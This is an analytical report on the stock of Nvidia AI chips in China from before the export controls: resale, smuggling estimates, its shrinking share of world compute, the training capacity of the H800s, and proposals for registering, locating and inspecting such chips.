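Demand for used chips rose in August 2025, after Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20. In *China reportedly turning to second-hand Nvidia A100, H100 GPUs after H20 ban*, Li reported a surge of retired equipment from overseas. Chips that arrived after the controls are not part of the pre-control stock, but they compete with it for buyers. Tom's Hardware, drawing on the same reporting, wrote in *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* that companies dismantled A100 and H100 systems and rebuilt them into cheap inference servers.

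The A100 appeals to buyers largely because of its price. An eight-chip A100 server cost about 200,000 yuan in late 2025, while an H20 server had cost more than 1 million yuan that July, according to Techzine's *Illegal Nvidia chips repaired en masse in China*. Each H20 has twice the A100's memory bandwidth, but at those prices A100s provided 2.5 times as much bandwidth per yuan and about ten times as much arithmetic speed.

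By June 2026 an A100 server cost as much as 600,000 yuan, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026), which cites a Financial Times story. At about 7 yuan to the dollar, the price per chip, including a share of the server, had risen from roughly $3,600 to $10,700. That moved the A100 from the low end to the middle of asking prices elsewhere.

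The markup on new chips is much larger. In November 2026, sellers in China were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the American price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026).

Capital Brief, citing Reuters, reported that tender documents show dozens of Chinese organizations, some governmental or military, bought small numbers of A100s, H100s, A800s and H800s after the bans. They bought from little-known Chinese sellers, not from Nvidia or its approved retailers. Many larger companies keep Nvidia equipment off their books for fear of US sanctions, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*.

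### Whether controls lengthen the life of old chips

Notebookcheck's *China’s AI boom runs on refurbished Nvidia GPUs as export limits bite* argues that American controls and Chinese support for domestic chips keep older Nvidia hardware useful for longer. This could happen because replacing old chips takes longer to pay off when new servers are more expensive. In the replacement calculation, an owner of H100s with limited power recovers the cost of switching in 16 months at the American price of a B300 server, but would need about nine years at $3.4 million per server and American rents. Rents in China may be higher, which would shorten the wait, but few owners would scrap a working chip on those terms.

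The tripling of A100 prices fits this explanation, since it followed a crackdown on smuggling and a freeze at Chinese customs. American controls were only part of the cause, because Beijing's own restrictions also reduced the supply of H20s and H200s. Old chips became more expensive even where no controls applied, with rents for H100s on one-year contracts rising 38 percent between October 2025 and March 2026. Prices in China rose much more, which suggests that restrictions made the worldwide shortage worse there, though server prices and chip rents are not directly comparable.

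Chinese-made chips and underused data centers could instead lower the value of old Nvidia hardware by giving customers alternatives. Rental prices in 2024 support this view. Chinese data centers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Two years of controls had evidently not made A100s scarce enough to raise rents above American levels. Low demand or a plentiful supply of smuggled chips could explain the difference.

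That slack had largely disappeared by 2026. Cloud companies in China and abroad raised their prices for AI computing by up to 34 percent in the first half of the year, according to 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), a Chinese financial report. A100 prices rose despite the availability of domestic chips, which officials wanted companies to use for inference, the work A100s are best suited to.

The controls therefore probably made old chips in China more valuable in 2026, but it is too early to know whether they also extended the chips' working lives, because American companies still run A100s too. The clearest evidence would be Chinese owners keeping A100s in service after cloud companies elsewhere have retired theirs.

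### How resale scatters clusters

A manufacturer's sales records show who first bought a chip. They become less useful each time someone resells one. A company with 10,000 A100s has 1,250 eight-chip servers, and it can sell them to many different buyers. If one server in ten changed hands each year, about 510 of them would have left the first owner after five years:

1,250 × (1 − 0.9^5) = 512

Traders also split up servers. The board on eBay held eight A100s without the rest of the server, and Chinese workshops combine chips from several systems into new systems. A record of complete servers would no longer match the equipment in use. Refurbishing companies buy from large cloud providers and sell to smaller operators and research institutions, which adds at least one more owner.

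New controls can prompt resale. After the November 2026 rule on remote access, sellers reportedly put thousands of B300s on the market (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). A vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians, so a chip may not even be in the country of its last known owner.

The owner and the user of a chip can also be different. SemiAnalysis heard of customers who rented clusters, divided them up and sublet the parts. A Chinese company that keeps Nvidia hardware off its books may be the main user of chips that someone else owns.

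Loans secured by chips sometimes leave a better record than sales, because lenders need to document their collateral. ARPU reports that CoreWeave has borrowed more than $21 billion against its GPUs. In November 2026, EconoTimes reported that loan documents filed in China linked a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips to a site in Shanghai connected with Megaspeed.

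## How large the old stock is, and how fast its share falls

By the end of 2025, Chinese customers had lawfully bought foreign AI chips equal to about 460,000 H100e, or 2.3 percent of the roughly 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. By late 2026 the share had probably dropped below 1 percent because sales elsewhere were growing fast. But the chips that still work can do as much as before. If gathered in one place, the H800s alone could nearly match the largest training run known from 2025.

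### Lawful, smuggled, domestic and rented chips

ChinaTalk's counts of A100s, A800s, H800s, H20s and AMD chips, in that order, give the total in H100e:

62,363 + 38,175 + 116,423 + 223,658 + 22,105 = 462,724

ChinaTalk's 90 percent range for this total is 395,000 to 570,000, or 2.0 to 2.9 percent of the world's 20 million. The table compares the total with the other computing power that Chinese companies could use.

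| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought lawfully | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 2.3% |
| Smuggled chips, lower estimate | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 2.3% |
| Smuggled chips, higher estimate | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 3.3% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 4.5% |
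| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 5.1% |
| Total, with the lower smuggling estimate | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 14% |

The higher smuggling estimate comes from Epoch AI, which used two methods. It first added up the diverted or missing chips reported in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. After correcting for false allegations and undetected cases, its median was about 530,000. Separately, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each handled, which gave about 700,000. Its combined median is 660,000. The wide range mainly reflects uncertainty about the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch AI puts between 10 and 80 percent.

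ChinaTalk's estimate is lower than Epoch AI's, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each equal to about 2.5 H100s. ChinaTalk also counts fewer chips (378,000, compared with Epoch AI's 466,000), but this accounts for less of the difference.

Customs records provide some separate evidence of large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Ignoring the cost of the rest of each server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 128,000 H100s at $25,000 each, or enough B200s at $37,000 each to equal 220,000 H100s. But these records cover only one route and can't show which median is closer to the truth.

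Chips physically in China therefore totaled between 1.8 and 2.0 million H100e, about a quarter of them bought lawfully. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put China's share of the world's computing power since 2022 at about 10 percent, including Chinese-made chips. If the share was similar at the end of 2025, China had about 2 million H100e. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei had by then supplied China with more computing power, at least on paper, than Nvidia had through lawful sales.

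The 2.3 percent figure is a share of all chips sold, including new ones not yet installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Nearly all the pre-control chips had been in China for more than six months. If all of them were running, they made up between 2.9 and 3.9 percent of the world's working capacity.

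Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e in December 2025 and that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers it covers, used 615,000. All the foreign chips that China had lawfully bought since 2020 were equal to about three-quarters of the amount SpaceXAI used, but still exceeded the roughly 386,000 H100e that OpenAI had used a year earlier.

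### The demand-side check

ChinaTalk also estimates China's computing power from the work its chips do. It calculates that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation, surveillance and other services would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. It assumes that chips installed for such work are busy 55 percent of the time, so China needs about 431,000 H100e for inference.

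For training, ChinaTalk started from DeepSeek's reported 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3 and raised it by half, assuming that Chinese companies understate their training. It then estimated how many runs of various sizes Chinese developers carry out, which gave a total of 298 million H100e-hours a year. Supplying those hours takes 128,000 H100e if training clusters run for four months a year at 80 percent utilization. Inference and training together need at least about 558,000 H100e.

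In the last step, ChinaTalk assumes that only 20 percent of China's chips are in use at a given moment, since others are in transit, in reserve or awaiting installation:

558,000 / 0.20 = 2.8 million

The result matches ChinaTalk's count of chips almost exactly, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the 20 percent figure is a guess based on conversations and other published guesses. Assuming 30 percent gives 1.9 million H100e, and 10 percent gives 5.6 million.

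The calculation also appears to count idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20 percent as the share of all purchased chips that are in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes chips that sit idle overnight or between training runs. The computing power in use is 237,000 H100e for inference plus a year-round average of 34,000 for training. Their sum divided by 20 percent is about 1.4 million, half of ChinaTalk's figure. The demand estimate is therefore compatible with a total of 2.8 million H100e, but also with a much smaller one.

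### How fast the share declines

The stock's share of the world's computing power at time *t* is the surviving part of each year's sales, converted to H100e, divided by the world total:

share(t) = sum over years y of [chips sold in y × H100e per chip × (1 − f)^(t − y)] / world total(t)

Here *f* is the annual failure rate, for which 3 and 9 percent are reasonable low and high values. Lawful sales to China fall into three groups. The A100s were about 4.5 years old on average at the end of 2025, the A800s and H800s about 2.5 years, and the H20s about 1.2 years. For the H800s, the low failure rate gives:

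116,423 × 1 × 0.97^2.5 = 107,900 H100e

Adding the other chips gives 435,000 H100e still working at the end of 2025 with the low failure rate, or 382,000 with the high one.

The calculation starts with a world total of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled during that year, so about 13.3 million H100e must have been sold. Its latest growth estimate, by Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, is that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. An older Epoch AI estimate, a factor of 3.3 a year, covers the period since 2022, including the surge of 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold.

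At the newer rate, worldwide sales would be about 33 million H100e in 2026, which is plausible because Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million. At that pace, Nvidia would ship as much computing power about every week as China's entire pre-control stock contains. Google's chips add considerably to the total. Its supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026 (You, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*).

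| End of year | World total (millions of H100e) | Stock at 3% failures | Share | Stock at 9% failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 435,000 | 2.2% | 382,000 | 1.9% |
| 2026 | 53 | 421,000 | 0.79% | 348,000 | 0.65% |
| 2027 | 137 | 409,000 | 0.30% | 317,000 | 0.23% |
| 2028 | 345 | 397,000 | 0.11% | 288,000 | 0.083% |
| 2029 | 866 | 385,000 | 0.044% | 262,000 | 0.030% |
| 2030 | 2,168 | 373,000 | 0.017% | 239,000 | 0.011% |

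The old stock's share falls almost entirely because the world total grows. Between 2025 and 2030 that total increases 108-fold, while failures remove 14 percent of the old stock at the low failure rate and 38 percent at the high one. Even if no chip had ever failed, the share in 2030 would be only 0.021 percent.

The later rows are extrapolations, and the growth they are based on would be extremely expensive. Epoch AI expects annual spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. It also says that chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. If that improvement continued, spending would have to nearly double every year to sustain 2.5-fold growth, and would pass $13 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

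Even if annual sales stayed at their 2026 level of 33 million H100e, the world total would reach 187 million in 2030, and the old stock's share would still be only 0.13 to 0.20 percent. Subtracting failed chips from the world total as well as from the old stock would raise these shares by up to a quarter.

The stock's share of the world's inference capacity might fall even faster. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, by Epoch AI's broader index, capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much in a year as 8-bit computing power. But the stock probably began with a larger share of inference capacity than its H100e total suggests, because the H20s have fast memory.

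The old stock's share falls more slowly in China than worldwide. Huawei's estimated production for 2026 is 880,000 H100e, nearly twice the whole pre-control stock, and Nvidia's licensed H200s add a little more. These additions alone would reduce the old stock's share of computing power in China from about a quarter to roughly 15 percent by the end of 2026. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei increased its production fivefold, its output would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. Old Nvidia chips can therefore become a negligible part of the world's supply while Chinese companies still depend on them.

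### What the H800s could train

The H800s are the best of the pre-control chips for training. To find the largest training run they could support, multiply their number by their peak 16-bit speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run. DeepSeek achieved about 40 percent with its own H800s, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds:

116,423 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 4.0 × 10^26 operations

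That is about a hundred times the computation DeepSeek used for V3. All the H800s in China could repeat V3's training in one day. 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek mostly used, could raise the maximum further.

Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10^26 operations, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The H800s could do four-fifths of that in 100 days. But Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the trend held, the largest runs in late 2026 used around ten times as much computation as Grok 4's, and the H800s would need more than three years to match one.

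Legal thresholds are much lower. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26. A training run on the pooled H800s would pass the first threshold in two and a half days and the second in 25 days.

At the same utilization, a developer could reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in 100 days with about 2,900 H800s, and the threshold of 10^26 with about 29,000, a quarter of the total. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s could reach 10^25 in about three months.

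Wear reduces these figures only gradually. At the end of 2030, the H800s still working could perform 2.0 × 10^26 to 3.2 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, depending on the failure rate.

### Obstacles to gathering the chips

The main objection to this calculation is that nobody in China is known to have anywhere near 116,000 H800s in one place. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048, and the biggest known orders from this period came from several large internet companies. A cluster of 10,000 H800s could perform 3.4 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is above the EU's threshold but less than a tenth of the theoretical maximum.

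Epoch AI's list of the largest AI data centers begins with Google's 80,000 H100e in August 2024. Colossus 1, built by Elon Musk's xAI, reached 100,000 the next month and 200,000 in February 2025. If all the H800s had been pooled in one cluster, it would have held the record between those two Colossus milestones. But the record has since doubled every seven months, and the largest sites have passed half a million H100e.

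The Chinese government could in theory order companies to hand over their chips, but it would then have to move more than 14,000 eight-chip servers and build a network for them. It could instead leave the servers in place and connect the sites, but training would slow down whenever distant chips had to exchange results. Data centers designed for inference often have only modest links between servers, so even chips at the same site may be poorly suited to one large training run.

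Limited memory makes slow links a bigger problem. An H800 holds 80 gigabytes, so a model several times the size of V3 would have to spread over several times as many chips. Those chips would have more data to send one another over the same network.

Power is a smaller obstacle for the H800s. At 700 watts each, together they draw about 81 megawatts. A data center typically uses about twice as much power as its chips, according to Epoch AI, so the total would be around 160 megawatts. By comparison, Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1.1 gigawatts.

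Electricity use matters more for the whole stock because there are so many H20s. By the same calculation, all the A100s, A800s, H800s and H20s together would need about 1.6 gigawatts. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and got four times as much computing power from it as these chips would provide.

These obstacles limit a single very large training run much more than smaller ones. Owners of separate clusters could train dozens of models with 10^25 operations each in the same 100 days without moving any servers.

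### Better algorithms on a fixed stock

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computation by improving model design, training data and training methods. The same chips can therefore produce better models each year, as long as the chips don't fail faster than the methods improve.

The online reference *Compute & Hardware* cites research by Epoch AI that puts the rate at a doubling of efficiency every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 14 months. A doubling every 8 months is a 2.8-fold improvement each year. With 9 percent of chips failing annually, the stock's effective computing power would still grow 2.6 times a year:

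2.83 × 0.91 = 2.57

Even if efficiency doubled only every 14 months, about 45 percent of the chips would have to fail every year to cancel out the improvement, which is five times the high failure rate.

The next table applies both rates to the H800s and assumes 9 percent failures. Its last two columns show how much computation the same result would have required with late-2025 methods.

| End of year | Operations in 100 days | Equivalent if efficiency doubles every 14 months | Equivalent if it doubles every 8 months |
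|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^26 | 8.1 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 5.4 × 10^27 |
| 2030 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^27 | 3.6 × 10^28 |

By 2030, the stock of H800s would have lost over a third of its remaining chips but would be 12 to 113 times as useful for training. The tenfold difference between the two columns comes entirely from the assumed rate of improvement, so it is much more certain that usefulness would increase than by how much.

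Some evidence suggests faster progress. V3 matched Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, with about a tenth of the operations per token. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, which wouldn't help the owner of an old chip.

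Some improvements don't work on old chips. The A100 can't use the 8-bit floating-point format in which DeepSeek trained V3, and no pre-control chip has hardware for the 4-bit formats of the Blackwell generation. Developers also increasingly design models for systems that link dozens of chips at high speed. An industry-wide rate of improvement therefore probably overstates the gain on A100s, and perhaps on H800s.

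Finding better methods takes computing power too. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Chinese developers with a fixed stock of chips could run fewer experiments and would rely more on methods that others publish. DeepSeek has published many of its methods, but the largest American developers keep most of theirs secret.

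Better algorithms also don't restore the stock's relative position, because owners of new chips can use them too. If leading developers increase their computation fivefold a year and everyone has the same methods, the H800s fall behind the frontier by a factor of more than five each year. They could still train better models every year as algorithms improve.

### When the share matters and when the amount does

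The old stock's share matters most in competition. A company trying to build the best model, or to find new methods first, is at a disadvantage if its rivals can run fifty experiments for each of its own. The same is true of a cloud company competing for customers, or of a government that wants its country to lead in AI. For these purposes, the pre-control stock was already minor in 2025 and will soon be negligible outside China.

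The absolute size of the old stock matters for any task whose computing requirement does not depend on how many chips others have. Training a model that can help design a weapon is one such task, and better algorithms reduce the computation it requires over time. A competitor's larger cluster may help defend against the risk from such a model, but does not remove it.

Using a model for harm can take very little computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3, a model whose parameters anyone can download, and found that it could build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. At the late November 2026 price of $2.95 an hour, $1,000 would rent one H100 for two weeks. Controls on the total number of chips can do little to prevent an attack that needs so few.

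Serving ordinary users also depends on how much computing power is available, and the old stock is large for that purpose. ChinaTalk estimates that 300 million casual AI users in China, who send a few short queries a day, need only about 1,000 H100e in total. If the pre-control chips still working at the end of 2025 were busy 55 percent of the time, they would supply as much computing power as 210,000 to 239,000 H100e running around the clock. That is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 237,000 H100e for all inference in China.

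However, ChinaTalk notes that global AI use, measured in tokens, has grown about fivefold a year. If Chinese demand for inference grew as fast and models needed as much computation per token as before, the stock could meet less than a fifth of that demand a year later.

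## Whether chips already abroad can be brought under oversight

Governments could monitor some of the chips already abroad, mainly those in large data centers and in countries willing to cooperate. They would need the Chinese government's consent to monitor most of the pre-control chips in China. Nearly all of those chips are not subject to any license condition, reporting duty or inspection.

Most proposals for monitoring AI computing power begin with new chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would register every powerful chip in a central database at the factory and record each later owner. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an international registry for "new cutting-edge AI chips". New chips are easy to register because only a few factories make them. But an A100 that a company in Hangzhou bought in 2021 was not registered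 at the factory, and Nvidia didn't design it to report its location or what it is computing.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. They found that the proposals focus mostly on preventing misuse of chips that are already monitored, and less on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for dangerous work.

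### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, which identifies it. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so the time for the round trip sets a maximum distance. For an answer that takes 10 milliseconds:

300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 kilometers

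A chip that answers a server in Singapore quickly enough can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometers away. A slow answer is much weaker evidence that the chip is far away, because network conditions also cause delays. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists unsolved problems including false alarms and data centers that owners keep off the internet for security.

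Location checks could work on some existing chips. Developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on one that will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, would cost under $1 million and a server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

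The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of verification. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026 gives the Commerce Secretary a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must help show whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", but it doesn't have to be a location check. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier text, also allows periodic audits at the buyer's site and certifications by American companies that control the chips.

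Like the existing export rules, the bill would therefore apply to an old chip only when someone moves or transfers it. An audit might then satisfy the requirement without any change to the hardware. The bill would do little about the H20s in China, because Nvidia sold them there lawfully.

In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, which quotes the March text, Rehman (2026) criticizes the bill's deadlines. The original bill allowed 180 days for the first requirement. Stronger mechanisms could now take about four years, with two for the department to assess them and two more to require them. Rehman also objects that the bill asks for periodic rather than random inspections and lets the department choose whether to keep records of each exported chip's location and user. Those records would be the most useful part of the bill for any later attempt to find old chips.

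The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the federal government about $12 million through 2031.

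The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that senators planned to attach it to the annual defense bill. Negotiations continued in November. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of bills on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). If the act passed that month, its main requirement could start as late as December 2027.

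### Updating old chips

Firmware updates could be used to monitor a chip's work as well as its location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the H100 already has counters for its operations, power use and traffic with other chips. Adapting these counters would be the cheapest way to monitor the work, but also the least reliable against a determined owner, because Nvidia built them to find faults. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) doubts that the security features of current chips are robust. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production, so a serious one could mean replacing millions of chips.

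An update also works only if the owner installs it. In third countries, operators that want new chips and technical support have a reason to cooperate, and a seller could make the update a condition of the next order. Chinese owners have less to gain while they can't buy Nvidia's best chips, and the Chinese government is suspicious of such features, as its investigation of the H20 showed.

### Registries and buybacks

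A registry of old chips would have to begin with a census. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests compiling one from manufacturers' records and any government registries, then recalling some of the chips to fit them with monitoring hardware. It favors registering even small holdings, because a registry costs little and would make stricter oversight easier later.

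US government records are a weak starting point. Avellar and Grunewald explain that license applications and export filings show cumulative shipments, not what a site holds today. Most chips exported before the controls needed no license, so no applications exist for them. Nvidia and the server manufacturers know their first customers, but many of the chips have since been resold.

Avellar and Grunewald propose checking a registry by asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. They argue that this would cause little disruption to data centers, because operators already remove chips that fail. At a supercomputing center in Illinois, staff replaced about 0.45 percent of 1,056 A100s and H100s each year. That is far below the failure rates of 3 to 9 percent that Meta's data imply, so old chips may go out of service even more slowly than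 those rates suggest.

Governments could also buy old chips. Chinese customers originally spent roughly $25 billion on A100s, A800s, H800s and H20s, about $18 billion of it on H20s. Buying the other three models at their original prices would cost around $7 billion, though A100s have held much of their value in China.

An exchange for new, monitored chips looks cheaper. The four models equal about 440,000 H100e. If one B200 replaces 2.5 H100e and costs $37,000:

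440,000 / 2.5 × $37,000 = $6.5 billion

But these 176,000 B200s, at 8 terabytes per second each, would have only a fifth of the old chips' combined memory bandwidth. Companies that use H20s to serve models would want far more B200s in return. The United States would also have to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China, which it has refused to do.

### Finding data centers by their power use and cooling

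Satellites can find large data centers without the host country's help. Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical lower limit at about 10 megawatts, the power needed for 10,000 H100s. In a test, a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site above that size and missed all four below it.

A 10-megawatt data center is easier to detect than a 1-megawatt one largely because of its cooling equipment. It may occupy only 2,000 square meters but need an array of cooling towers, which is unusual for such a small building. A 1-megawatt data center can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. Smaller data centers are also harder to identify from electricity records, and even a 10-megawatt one can resemble a cryptocurrency mine or a factory that runs around the clock.

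Old chips are easier to find for a given amount of computing power, because they use more electricity. With the same allowance for cooling and other equipment, 10 megawatts supports about 17,500 A100s or H20s:

17,500 × 0.315 = 5,500 H100e in A100s

17,500 × 0.15 = 2,600 H100e in H20s

Even so, the best-documented Chinese clusters were probably too small for this method. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s would need about 6 megawatts, and DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s about 2 megawatts. Both clusters became known because the companies' engineers wrote about them.

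Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. That is few enough for inspectors to visit them all, if the host countries agreed. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a state might manage to hide even a site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

### Shavit's scheme for checking training runs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to enforce rules on large training runs without inspecting every chip. Firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the model in a chip's memory. Developers would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots on a random sample of chips matched those records.

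The sample can be small because one suspicious snapshot is enough to expose a run. If a prohibited run used a share *q* of an owner's chips, and each of those chips has a probability *r* of holding a snapshot from it, the chance of catching the run by inspecting *s* chips is:

1 − (1 − q × r)^s

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and performs 10^25 operations beyond a legal limit in 30 days. At full speed this takes about 3,860 chips, so *q* is 3.9 percent. With an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days, *r* is 95 percent. Inspectors who checked 62 chips that month would have a 90 percent chance of catching the run.

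Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could look for runs of this size across a world stock equivalent to roughly 30 million H100s. That stock will probably reach the equivalent of about 53 million H100s by the end of 2026, which would raise the estimate to around 410 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The calculation covers only chips on the inspectors' list. Shavit proposes compiling the list from the factory onward, but acknowledges that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Governments might be unable to update those chips or even find them. The system can therefore reliably detect only training runs too large to be done entirely on unlisted chips.

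Shavit accepts this gap because the old chips' importance "may gradually decrease with Moore's Law", the trend toward more powerful chips. The most advanced models, which Shavit considers the most important to monitor, would probably need large numbers of new chips. The old stock's falling share of world computing power supports this argument, as does the estimate that all of China's H800s together would need more than three years to match one of the largest training runs of late 2026.

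### The 2025 draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue against waiting for old chips to lose importance. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24.

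Countries would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100e into a declared, monitored site. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, and large data centers could stay where they are. A cluster also counts if it has more memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. This second test makes a large difference for old chips:

| Chip | Smallest number above the computing limit | Smallest number above the memory limit |
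|---|---|---|
| A100 or A800 (80 GB) | 51 | 17 |
| H800 (80 GB) | 17 | 17 |
| H20 (96 GB) | 107 | 14 |

Two ordinary eight-chip H20 servers would therefore be enough to require monitoring if they were in the same place.

The draft gives countries 120 days to find and move all such clusters and to submit a register of them, which they must then update at least every 90 days. An appendix sets out a more gradual schedule, with different methods for finding undeclared clusters of each size:

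| Size of cluster (H100e) | Deadline for registration | Methods that domestic authorities would rely on |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | Satellite images, sales records, inspections |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews with technicians, inspections |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | Mandatory reports, interviews, monitoring of the black market |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | Mandatory reports, compensation for owners, monitoring of the black market |

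The two-year deadline for the smallest clusters conflicts with the 120-day rule but is probably more realistic, since Scher and colleagues expect clusters below 100 H100e to be difficult to find. They suggest collecting sales records from "the previous few years", but records for the A100 would have to go back to 2020.

The draft also treats broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and bans salvaging or reselling their parts without permission. Chinese repair shops that keep old servers running with parts from other servers would need approval.

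### How much unmonitored computing power is tolerable

Shavit and Scher's group disagree mainly about what makes a model dangerous. Shavit is most concerned with models near the frontier, while Scher's group argues that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips". Scher's group expects better algorithms to cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, and would restrict AI research to slow this down.

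These positions differ widely on a cluster like High-Flyer's. Its A100s could perform 10^25 operations in about three months, which is only 2 percent of the estimate for Grok 4, so under Shavit's reasoning a government could tolerate such a cluster as frontier runs grew. The cluster would be a serious violation of the draft agreement, because it could reach the banned level of 10^24 operations in about nine days.

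Other proposals fall between the two. Among those Koopmanschap and Barten compare, *A Narrow Path* would start oversight at the speed of about 100 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* would start it at about 1,000. High-Flyer's cluster, equal to about 3,150 H100s, exceeds both thresholds. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* sets a looser goal of reducing unaccounted-for computing power until it is comparable to other marginal sources, such as consumer chips.

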